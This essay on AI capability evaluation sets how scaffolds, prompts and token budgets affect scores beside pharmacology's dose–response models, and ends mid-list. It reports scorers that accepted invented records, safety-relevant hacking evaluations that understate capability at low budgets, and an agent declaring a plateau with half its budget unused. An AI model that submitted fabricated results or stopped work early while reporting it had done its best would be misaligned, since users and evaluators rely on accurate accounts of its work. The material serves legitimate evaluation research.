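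Prunty and colleagues measured the size of the problem on 20 simulated agents whose true capabilities they knew. When they estimated a separate intercept for each agent, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was 0.12. With one intercept shared by all the agents, it was 0.98. The correlation between true and estimated profile shapes was 0.92 either way. Estimates with separate intercepts correctly predicted which of two agents suited a job better 53% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 90% for estimates with a shared intercept.

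The improvement comes from assuming a common intercept, which was true in the simulation. Prunty and colleagues also generated and analysed the answers with the same formula, and they say the exercise doesn't show whether real systems follow it. If a real prompt suits one model better than another, assuming a common intercept means counting that advantage as capability. Adding or removing agents can also move the common reference point, so overall levels from separate analyses aren't comparable.

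### The same answers under different theories

Jo and Wilson argue that even a tester who holds the setup constant must assume a theory of what capability is. Reporting average accuracy already assumes classical test theory, in which a score is a true value plus random error that averages out to zero. This may be reasonable for people, whose mistakes are fairly random. But a model responds to phrasing systematically, and a benchmark usually has one phrasing per question, often from the same few authors, so the resulting errors may all be in the same direction.

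Their remedy is to test several phrasings of each question and assume that the shifts average to zero over all the natural ways of asking it. They show that without this assumption, the phrasing term can absorb the ability, so neither can be identified. The assumption also means that the tester is estimating ability averaged over phrasings. This doesn't suit a tester who defines capability as the best score in a class of setups. Relative to the best setup, every shift is zero or negative, so the average over phrasings understates the capability unless phrasing makes no difference.

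To see how much the theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families on eight tasks with varied phrasings. They kept the sampling settings and context fixed and analysed the answers in four ways. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any word in a list belongs to a given category. Its estimated ability under item response theory (IRT) was nevertheless lower on sarcasm, because the sarcasm questions were easier.

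Two of the analyses estimated named skills, and they differed on social reasoning. One included world knowledge as a separate skill, so it could attribute poor results on film recommendations and causal judgement to missing knowledge. Its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher than the other's, even though both analyses used the same answers.

Average accuracy and IRT generally ranked the models in the same order, so some of the experiment's conclusions don't depend on the choice of theory. The choice did affect how far apart the models seemed and claims about particular skills, which are the claims people tend to make when they say what a model can do. All seven models are old and weak by present standards, though the logic doesn't depend on their strength.

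### What one score does establish

A success is an existence proof. If a model scores 40% under some setup, then at least one setup gets 40% out of it, and the best score in any class that includes this setup is at least 40%, give or take sampling noise. A failure puts no comparable limit on the other side. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. (A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.)

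A high score shows what the model and the setup can do together, and only if the scorer checks the work properly. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent has to download pages of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean table. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, moved through the pages and removed duplicates, so the models had almost nothing left to decide. The scorer also checked only the form of the submission and never compared the records with the true ones, so a table of invented records got the same score as the correct table.

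The researchers then returned the decisions to the models and scored the records against the truth. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. In a further experiment with seven models, neither change was enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about the model only if the model itself makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to test. Otherwise, the tester should return those decisions to the model or label the score as the performance of a system.

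A score near the maximum also limits the gap, which can't exceed the distance to the top of the scale. Whichever formula is true, a model that scores 97% has at most three points of hidden performance on that test, and fewer if mistakes in the answer key put the real maximum below 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored much further from the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 under the common harness, and OpenAI's own harness seems to have closed nearly all of that distance.

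This limit gives no information about performance on harder tasks, and it makes the test poor at telling strong models apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores had bunched together. Small differences among such scores may come from the prompt or from chance.

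If one model scores 50% and another 73% with the same scaffold and budget, the second does better in those conditions, which is all a buyer who will use those conditions needs to know. Under the additive formula, the second model's ability is one unit higher, so it would also lead under any other setup the two models shared. But that lead may not hold if setups suit some models better than others, because the same setup may then draw out most of one model's capability and little of another's.

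### When only the deployed system matters

Some people would say that separating capability from elicitation doesn't matter in practice, because nobody uses bare weights. A company that buys a coding agent wants to know how well the agent writes code, and has no reason to care how much of that performance comes from the model or the scaffold.

This is correct for that company. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model with several scaffolds when the model is the object of study, but says that scaffold variation can count as part of what is measured when the object is the deployed system. However, other people use the same published score for different purposes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes three incompatible ways people interpret a score: as a property of the model when they compare papers, of the benchmark when they track the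 field's progress, and of the agent when they decide what to deploy. The objection supports only the last interpretation.

Jo and Wilson discuss the related view that benchmarks should mainly predict real-world outcomes. They agree that prediction matters and answer that an explicit theory of capability clarifies what a tester is predicting. A stronger answer is that predicting performance under a new setup requires separating capability from elicitation. In the multiplicative example, the agent scores 40%. A new scaffold that elicited the model's full capability would double that score if the ceiling were 0.8 but leave it unchanged if the ceiling were 0.4, so the company can't tell from today's score whether the upgrade is worth buying. Ge and colleagues split ability between model and scaffold to predict how well untested combinations will perform.

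The objection applies less to safety testers than to buyers, because the people safety testers worry about may modify the system they were sold. Voudouris and colleagues argue that every evaluation should examine the system people use, but that safety evaluations may also need to examine the base model more thoroughly. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no single deployed system to test, because anyone who downloads the weights can build a different one.

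## Efficacy and potency in pharmacology

Pharmacologists face a similar problem. A tissue's response to one dose of a drug depends on what the drug can do and how much the tissue received, so pharmacologists usually test a range of doses and plot a dose–response curve. The curve separates the drug's maximal effect from the dose needed to produce a given effect. Explaining those two numbers is harder, because different combinations of causes can produce the same curve.

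### The Hill equation

The usual formula for the curve is the Hill equation:

E = Emax · C^n / (EC50^n + C^n)

E is the size of the effect, such as the force of a muscle's contraction, and C is the concentration of the drug. Emax is the plateau that the effect approaches as the concentration rises. EC50 is the concentration that produces half of Emax, whatever the value of n. The exponent n, the Hill coefficient, sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the plateau takes an 81-fold increase in concentration when n = 1 and a ninefold increase when n = 2.

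*Dose-Response Relationships*, Farinde's page in the Merck Manual, defines potency as the curve's location along the dose axis and maximal efficacy as the greatest attainable response. A drug can have high potency and low maximal efficacy, or the reverse. For example, of two invented drugs with n = 1, Drug L (EC50 = 1, Emax = 40) is more potent but has a lower plateau than Drug H (EC50 = 10, Emax = 100).

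| Concentration | Effect of drug L | Effect of drug H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 66.7 |
| 100 | 39.6 | 90.9 |

The curves cross at a concentration of 5. An experiment at a concentration of 1 would show drug L to be more than twice as effective as drug H, and one at 100 would show the reverse. Both results would be correct at the concentration tested, but neither would show the plateaus.

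L's lower EC50 does not make it more potent at every effect level, because each EC50 refers to half of that drug's own maximum. L needs a lower concentration than H to produce an effect of 20 (1 versus 2.5), but a higher one to produce an effect of 35 (7 versus 5.4), and it cannot produce an effect of 50 at any concentration.

Two such curves do not always cross. With n = 1, the effect at very low concentrations is roughly C × Emax/EC50, so the drug with the lower plateau has the larger effect there only if its ratio of Emax to EC50 is higher. The ratio is 40 for L and 10 for H. If L had an EC50 of 5, its ratio would be 8, and H would have the larger effect at every dose despite its higher EC50.

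### Affinity and intrinsic efficacy

Many drugs act by binding to receptors, which are proteins that respond to chemical signals. An agonist activates the receptor it binds to, and an antagonist occupies the receptor without activating it. Pharmacologists measure a drug's affinity, or how readily it binds, by its dissociation constant K_A, the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the receptors. A lower K_A means a higher affinity. In the simplest theory, a drug at concentration A occupies a fraction A/(A + K_A) of the receptors.

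Affinity can't explain why some agonists have smaller maximal effects than others, since any of them will occupy nearly every receptor at a high enough concentration. In 1956 R. P. Stephenson reported on a series of closely related compounds that were about equally potent on guinea-pig intestine but had different maximal effects. He concluded that bound drugs differ in their power to produce a response, and he called this power efficacy. *The affinity–efficacy problem* (Higham and Colquhoun, 2024) explains that Stephenson made the response a function of efficacy multiplied by occupancy. He didn't know the function but assumed that it was the same for all agonists.

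"Efficacy" has since meant either the plateau, which pharmacologists can read off a complete curve, or Stephenson's quantity, better called intrinsic efficacy, which they have to infer. Colquhoun (2005) recalls a big debate around 1960 between supporters of Stephenson's approach and a Dutch group that used a drug's observed maximum relative to that of other drugs.

A partial agonist can't produce as large an effect as some other agonist at the same receptors in the same tissue, even when it occupies all of them. Pilocarpine is a partial agonist at muscarinic receptors, and acetylcholine is a full one. The definition has to mention the tissue because tissues differ in how strongly they amplify the signal from a receptor. In guinea-pig intestine, histamine produces close to the full response when it occupies only about 2% of the receptors (Buchwald 2025, *Quantification of signal amplification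 for receptors*). Pharmacologists call the receptors beyond those needed for a full response a receptor reserve, or "spare receptors". Buchwald dislikes the word "spare" because the tissue has no separate pool of receptors held back.

Amplification can make a partial agonist look like a full one. In *Applications and limitations of fitting of the operational model*, Jakubík, Randáková and colleagues (2019) gave pilocarpine and another agonist, carbachol, to hamster cells that carried one type of muscarinic receptor. They measured the response at two steps in the cells' signalling chain. At the earlier step, the production of inositol phosphates, pilocarpine reached about 43% of the estimated maximum and carbachol reached 61%. At the later step, the release of calcium, pilocarpine reached 95% and carbachol reached 97%. The drugs, cells and receptors were the same, so pilocarpine's intrinsic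 efficacy can't explain why its maximum response was higher at the later step.

### The operational model

Black and Leff (1983), in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism*, proposed a model that links the plateau and the EC50 to these underlying causes. It has two steps. If R0 is the total concentration of receptors, the concentration of occupied ones is

AR = R0 · A / (K_A + A)

The occupied receptors then produce the effect:

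E = Em · AR / (K_E + AR)

Em is the largest effect the tissue could produce through this pathway with any agonist. K_E is the concentration of occupied receptors that produces half of Em. Black and Leff gave the second step the same shape as the first because measured curves are commonly hyperbolas, the shape of the Hill equation with n = 1. If binding also follows a hyperbola, the link between binding and effect must be one too.

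Substituting the first equation into the second and writing τ for R0/K_E gives

E = Em · τ · A / (K_A + (1 + τ) · A)

Dividing the top and bottom by 1 + τ turns this into the Hill equation with n = 1, where

Emax = Em · τ / (1 + τ)

EC50 = K_A / (1 + τ)

The parameter τ measures how effective a drug is in a particular tissue. If τ is 10, the drug produces half of Em by occupying a tenth of the receptors. Because τ is R0 divided by K_E, it rises with the number of receptors as well as with the drug's intrinsic efficacy, so the same drug can have a different τ in different tissues.

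The formulas also show why potency is a poor guide to affinity. When τ rises from 1 to 10, the plateau rises from 50% to 91% of Em. When τ rises from 10 to 100, the plateau rises only from 91% to 99%, but the EC50 falls about ninefold. In a tissue with a large receptor reserve, higher intrinsic efficacy therefore shows up almost entirely as greater potency, just as higher affinity would.

### Different causes of the same curve

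Suppose a pharmacologist measures the effect at every possible dose, without error, and finds a curve with a plateau of 50 and an EC50 of 5:

E = 50A / (5 + A)

At least two explanations fit this curve:

| | Em | τ | K_A | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 100A / (10 + 2A) = 50A / (5 + A) |
| Explanation 2 | 60 | 5 | 30 | 300A / (30 + 6A) = 50A / (5 + A) |

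In Explanation 1, the tissue's maximum possible effect is 100, and the drug produces only half of it because its τ is low. In Explanation 2, the maximum is 60, and the drug produces most of it despite having only a third of the affinity it has in Explanation 1. Testing more doses can't show which explanation is right, because the two formulas agree at every dose. The model has three unknowns and the curve determines only two numbers, so any positive τ fits if Em is 50(1 + τ)/τ and K_A is 5(1 + τ).

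The curve shows that Em must be above 50, K_A must be above 5, and Em · τ/K_A must equal 10. But it sets no upper limit on Em, τ or K_A individually.

Jakubík and colleagues tried to estimate all three parameters by simulating noisy curves and fitting the operational model to each one separately. For a drug with a true τ of 10, the fit gave 10.28 with a standard deviation of more than eight million. The estimate was close to 10 only because they had started the fitting program at the true values. When they started it at other values, it gave wrong estimates.

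Janzén, Bergenholm and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Identifiability of Fundamental Pharmacodynamic Models*, call a model structurally unidentifiable if even perfect, noise-free data would leave at least one parameter undetermined. All 16 of the common drug-action models they analysed were unidentifiable in their original form. In each, the total number of receptors could not be determined separately from a parameter for how strongly the occupied ones act.

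They also fitted one of these models to clinical data on AZD1305, a drug for irregular heartbeat that lengthens part of the heart's electrical cycle. They already had the binding constant from laboratory measurements, but their estimate of the receptor total was 1.1 with a standard error of 252. When they replaced the two parameters they could not estimate separately with their ratio, τ, they got a usable estimate of 1.55 with a standard error of 0.16. The curve hardly changed. Its calculated plateau went from 117 to 116 milliseconds, and its EC50 from 0.36 to 0.35 micromolar.

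So a pharmacologist can predict the response to a new dose in the same tissue without knowing the causes of the curve, but needs to know them to predict the response of a tissue with fewer receptors. If half of the receptors disappeared, τ would halve. Explanation 1 would then give a plateau of 33.3 and an EC50 of 6.7, and Explanation 2 would give 42.9 and 8.6.

### Inactivating some of the receptors

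In the 1960s, Robert Furchgott introduced a method based on that difference. The experimenter measures a dose–response curve, treats the tissue with a chemical that permanently disables some of the receptors, washes the chemical out and measures the curve again. The experimenter does not need to know in advance what fraction of the receptors, q, still works.

Furchgott assumed that equal numbers of occupied receptors produce equal effects before and after the treatment. Suppose that concentration A before the treatment has the same effect as concentration A′ after it. Then

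A / (A + K_A) = q · A′ / (A′ + K_A)

which rearranges to

1/A = (1/q) · (1/A′) + (1 − q) / (q · K_A)

Plotting 1/A against 1/A′ for many matched pairs therefore gives a straight line. The slope gives q, which can be used with the intercept to find K_A. The experimenter doesn't need to know how occupied receptors produce the effect, only that the treatment leaves that process unchanged.

The plot has practical drawbacks. Taking reciprocals magnifies the errors at low concentrations, and experimenters rarely happen to test two concentrations with exactly the same effect. Buchwald (2022), in *Quantification of receptor binding from response data obtained at different receptor levels*, proposes fitting an ordinary curve with n = 1 to each set of data and calculating

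K_A = (Emax · EC50′ − Emax′ · EC50) / (Emax − Emax′)

where the primes mark the values after treatment. In the example, a second curve with a plateau of 33.3 and an EC50 of 6.7 gives a K_A of 10, and one with 42.9 and 8.6 gives 30. Once K_A is known, τ is K_A/EC50 − 1, and Em follows from the plateau. The second curve has settled which explanation is right.

The formula gives the correct K_A only if the treatment removed receptors and did nothing else. Suppose the chemical left the receptors alone but damaged the tissue, so that Em halved. The plateau would fall to 25 and the EC50 would stay at 5. The formula would then give a K_A of 5, whether the true value was 10 or 30, and no one could detect the error from the two curves. The method also assumes that the drug acts through a single type of receptor and pathway, and that binding follows the simple formula for occupancy.

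A tissue with a large receptor reserve poses a different problem, because it may still reach its full response after losing many receptors. The two plateaus are then nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, and small measurement errors produce large errors in K_A. Buchwald (2025), in *The flexibility of SABRE, a new quantitative receptor function model*, discusses such data for three drugs that act on adenosine receptors. The experiments had used only one level of inactivation, which lowered none of the plateaus.

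Experimenters can now also vary the number of receptors genetically. Jakubík and colleagues made five lines of cells in which the density of one muscarinic receptor ranged from 0.87 to 11.4 picomoles per milligram of protein. Under the operational model, the plateaus and EC50s of one drug across such lines should fall on a straight line:

Emax = Em − (Em/K_A) · EC50

The line gives Em and K_A, and each curve then gives its own τ. Carbachol's τ rose from 0.52 in the cell line with the fewest receptors to 6.75 in the one with the most. This approach assumes that the cell lines differ only in their number of receptors. The researchers estimated Em separately for three drugs and got 5.81, 5.77 and 5.68. This agreement supports the assumption, because Em should be the same for every drug if it is a property of the cells.

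Measuring K_A directly in a binding experiment didn't work in these cells. The experiment gave a K_A for carbachol about 70 times higher than the one from the response curves. With that value fixed, the model couldn't fit all five curves with a common Em. Jakubík and colleagues suspect that the binding experiment detected only receptors in their inactive form.

### Comparing with a full agonist

Another way to supply the missing number is to test a second drug. If a full agonist drives the same tissue all the way to Em, its plateau is Em, and the partial agonist's values follow:

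τ = Emax / (Em − Emax)

K_A = EC50 · (1 + τ)

For the curve with a plateau of 50 and an EC50 of 5, a full agonist that reached 100 would support Explanation 1, and one that reached 60 would support Explanation 2. The method needs no chemical treatment, but it can't determine τ or K_A for the full agonist itself, according to GraphPad's guide to its curve-fitting software.

Both drugs must act through the same receptors and pathway, and the full agonist must reach Em. A drug is often called "full" only because nobody has found one with a higher plateau. Suppose that Em is 100 but the reference drug has a τ of 10, so it stops at 91. For a partial agonist with a plateau of 50, the estimate of τ would be 1.2 instead of 1, a tolerable error. For one with a plateau of 85, it would be about 14 instead of 5.7, so the comparison works best for drugs that are clearly partial.

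### Whether affinity can be separated from activation

Higham and Colquhoun raise a more basic objection to both Furchgott's method and the operational model, which treat K_A as a measure of binding alone. But an agonist works by changing the shape of its receptor, and that change affects how tightly the receptor holds the drug.

They explain this with a mechanism that José del Castillo and Bernard Katz proposed in 1957. The drug first binds to an inactive receptor, with a dissociation constant K_A for that step alone. The occupied receptor then switches back and forth between an inactive and an active shape. Let ε be the ratio of active to inactive occupied receptors once the system settles, which serves as a measure of intrinsic efficacy. A binding experiment counts both shapes as occupied, so it finds half of the receptors occupied at

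K_eff = K_A / (1 + ε)

If K_A is 100 nanomolar, a drug with an ε of 1 has a K_eff of 50 nanomolar, and one with an ε of 1,000 has a K_eff of about 0.1 nanomolar. The second drug seems to bind 500 times as tightly, although both have the same affinity in the first step. On this account, Furchgott's method and the operational model give K_eff at best, and the K_A of 10 in the worked example would partly reflect intrinsic efficacy.

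Measuring the plateau doesn't generally solve this. In the same mechanism, the greatest possible fraction of active receptors is ε/(1 + ε), which is 95.2% for an ε of 20 and 99.9% for an ε of 1,000. Researchers couldn't distinguish these values in most experiments. Higham and Colquhoun say that researchers have separated the two constants only by recording from single ion channels, which are receptors that open a pore in the cell's membrane. These recordings measure the response on an absolute scale, the share of time the channel spends open, and the timing of individual openings and closings gives the rate of each step.

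Onaran and Costa (2024) defend the older methods in *Why classical receptor theory, which ignores allostery, can effectively…*. They show that equations which include the change of shape contain the logic of the classical theory. Under certain conditions, classical estimates of intrinsic efficacy therefore correspond to a molecular quantity, the strength of the coupling between binding and activation. This doesn't contradict the point about K_A, and Higham and Colquhoun cite the same paper for the view that measurements at equilibrium can't recover the constants of the individual steps. A company may be able to use the classical methods to rank agonists by intrinsic efficacy, but a chemist can't rely on them to find out how well a molecule fits its binding site.

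## How performance changes with more samples and more tokens

Testers of language models can also plot performance curves. The inference budget is the easiest part of an elicitation setup to vary, because testers can raise it step by step while keeping the model, prompt and scaffold the same. The model can use a larger budget to make more separate attempts at each task or one longer attempt.

### Repeated attempts

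Testers usually average pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, over all the tasks in a benchmark. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

where E stands for the average. The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts, n. It is tempting to put the observed success rate into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this gives a biased answer. Take a task with p = 0.5, for which pass@2 is 75%. If the tester makes two attempts, the formula gives 0% when both fail, 75% when one succeeds and 100% when both do. Those outcomes have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the estimate averages 62.5%.

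Chen and colleagues' estimator removes the bias. If c of the n attempts succeed, the estimate for the task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain none, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. The simple formula would give 67%.

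Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The best temperature depended on the number of attempts. For one of the smaller versions, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, since a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of the 100 has to work. A tester who keeps the temperature that suits single attempts will therefore underestimate how many problems the model can solve with many attempts.

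The curve can distinguish between models that have the same score. Suppose Model A has a 0.2 probability of solving each task, while Model B always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per task (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 20% |

If the class of setups allows ten attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer, testing each model with only one attempt leaves an elicitation gap of 69 points for Model A and none for Model B.

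With one attempt per task, both models succeed on a fifth of tasks, so adding more tasks would not reveal this difference. Two attempts per task are enough, because A succeeds on both attempts for 4% of tasks and B does so for 20%. Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. For tasks drawn at random, the success counts from n attempts per task identify pass@k up to k = n. For larger k, they usually leave a range of possible values, however many tasks the tester adds.

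Singh and Singh examined how wide the range can be, using public records of 10,000 attempts per task by two Llama 3 models. For the smaller model on MATH, a set of competition problems, results from 16 attempts per task would be compatible with any pass@1000 from 83.2% to 99.9%, even with unlimited similar tasks. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to 93.2–93.4%. Researchers who forecast further ahead rely on an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, forecasts based on one common assumption understated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85.

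### Guessing and choosing

Guessing also produces correct answers if there are enough attempts. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a test set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model reached 100%. A program that picked one of the 30 answers at random would score 3% with one attempt, 29% with ten and 97% with a hundred.

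Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the fraction of tasks that a model solves on at least a share τ of its attempts. In the example above, Model A covers every task up to τ = 0.2 and none beyond it, while Model B covers 20% of the tasks all the way to τ = 1. The two measures are related by

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, and the weight shifts towards low reliability as k grows. At k = 10, 89% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.2. On harder variants of five kinds of maths problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 15% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1% at least four-fifths of the time. Reporting both ends is useful because they can move in opposite directions, as pass@1 and pass@256 sometimes do after reinforcement learning, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026).

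Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer, which is reasonable if a program can check it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised an open model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%. Without a checker, much of the gain can disappear. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of coding problems with one attempt and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used tests to pick the best of 100. When they instead picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

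An imperfect checker also limits the gains from repeated sampling. Suppose that a model writes a correct program on 10% of attempts and a faulty program that passes the tests on another 5%. If it keeps trying until a program passes, that program will be correct two times in three, and allowing more attempts won't improve those odds. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models produced more of these false passes on two sets of simple coding tasks. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also assigned a penalty to each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The models they tested are old, but the same limit applies to any model whose checker sometimes passes wrong answers.

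### Building a curve over tokens

For longer attempts, the tester usually plots success against the total tokens in a run. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this without a separate run for every budget. The tester sets a high cap, lets the model submit answers repeatedly and records the token count at its first correct answer. The run counts as a failure at every budget below that count and a success at every budget above it. The tester then averages over runs to produce the curve.

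Suppose five runs each have a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 400,000, 2 million and 9 million tokens, and two fail. The curve of success rate against token cap then steps up to 20%, 40% and 60% at those three points. The curve is accurate for smaller caps only if the model would have behaved the same way under them, which is doubtful if the scaffold reports the number of remaining tokens to the model.

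A curve of this kind can't go down, because a later mistake doesn't cancel an earlier success. It could not show the drop in Claude Fable 5.2's score between its two highest effort settings. In a secondary analysis, McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or the last submission of each run. Scores fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The cumulative curve therefore assumes a perfect checker, as pass@k does.

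To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, the researchers measured its slope at the cap:

slope = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score in percentage points. They called growth weak if the slope was below one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

They tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model learned whether each submission was correct, while in the other it learned only that the scaffold had saved its answer. The table pools both conditions. Its fourth column spreads each gain evenly over the logarithm of the budget, so that gains over wide and narrow budget ranges can be compared.

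| Benchmark | Typical budget → cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Curves at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 | All six rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 | Mixed |
| FrontierMath | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 | Older two flat, newer ones mostly rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K → 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench | 16K → 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 | All six flat |

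The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the cap was 1.4 times the typical budget. Its score was rising almost as steeply per tenfold increase in budget as the score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, so a single problem can change them substantially. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were correct and 8.3 when it didn't. The second figure is closer to what a user without an answer key would get.

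### Cybersecurity budgets

Token budgets have mattered most in tests of hacking skill. In March 2026, AISI reported on runs of up to 50 million tokens, and the security firm Irregular on runs of up to 1,000 turns, 10 to 50 times the usual limits. Before November 2025, larger budgets had rarely changed the results, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, because many models lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from failures. Newer models kept improving up to the largest budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

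Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so equal gains required more and more tokens. If a doubling adds four points, going from 2 million to 50 million tokens per attempt adds about 19, and gaining another 19 requires 1.25 billion. At the 50-million-token budget, AISI's average run cost about $10. AISI warns that it made too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

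McFadyen and colleagues later included AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and performance was still rising for all ten at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and Claude Mythos Preview at a high score short of the maximum. In a separate test on the same network, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so a test with a small token budget would have made the two look equal.

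A low token cap affects the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, or a little more slowly. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, and an hour-long one takes millions. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

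The token budget also affects the apparent rate of progress. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A tester who kept the old cap to make results comparable would underestimate the newest models more than the older ones.

### When a curve flattens

The HealthBench results show why a plateau is hard to interpret. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the cap to 10 million added almost nothing. But McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run of 10 million tokens with ten separate runs of 1 million each. The success rate, counting any answer above the median score as a success, was 50% for the single run and 78% for the best of the ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting a 5-million-token budget the same way raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. Starting afresh therefore improved HealthBench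 results even after longer runs had stopped helping, although the user would again need a way to pick the best answer.

Splitting the budget isn't always better. It added only three points on FrontierMath, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two strategies on four benchmarks with four agent systems, using budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measures performance in Elo ratings, a system from chess in which ten-to-one odds of winning correspond to a 400-point lead. If one batch of independent attempts is ten times as large as another, the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to be in the larger batch. Independent sampling therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. The agents kept improving throughout, but their gains shrank until they fell below that rate, after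 which new attempts were the better use of tokens.

Some plateaus appear because the runs have ended. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a judge model found at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback on correctness, this rule ended every HealthBench run and 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores can't change after the runs stop, so the flat part of the curve doesn't show whether using the remaining millions of tokens would have improved them. On TerminalBench, where every curve was still rising, 34% of the runs without feedback used their whole budget, far more than on any other benchmark.

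### How much of the budget an agent uses

In June 2026, researchers studied this kind of early stopping directly. Their agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to learn a hidden judge's preferences in poetry. It wrote a prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote poems from the prompt, and another copy of Opus 4.6 scored them as the judge. Each score used one label from a fixed budget, and the agent chose how many poems to submit at a time. The researchers then evaluated the agent's final prompt. They used five judges with different preferences and repeated each condition several times.

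They split a run's performance into efficiency, the improvement per unit of resource, and propensity, how much of the resource the agent uses before it stops. (Voudouris and colleagues use "propensity" more broadly, for behaviour that varies with incentives.) An agent that gains 0.1 per thousand labels and stops after 3,000 of its 10,000 ends at 0.3. It would reach 0.6 if it learned twice as fast from the same 3,000 labels, or if it learned at the same rate but used 6,000. These two cases have the same final score but can be told apart by plotting score against labels used. With no special help, Opus used more labels when its budget was larger, but a smaller share of the total.

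The simplest change was to add a short note to the prompt stating that the task was learnable, that a near-perfect prompt scoring around 9 existed, and that a score of around 4 was far below what the agent could reach. At a budget of 1,000 labels, this note raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412, and it also helped Opus. A longer version with general advice, such as testing different hypotheses and running controlled comparisons, improved Opus's results at every budget. The agents got more out of each label without using more labels. At 10,000 labels they also used about 1.3 times as many tokens, so part of the apparent gain per label came from more thinking.

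The researchers then tried four ways to keep the agent working:

- **Work-harder loop.** The scaffold saved each final submission and told the agent to keep improving it. In 13 of 15 runs at the largest budget, the agent later wrote that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas. On average, these runs had more than half their labels left.
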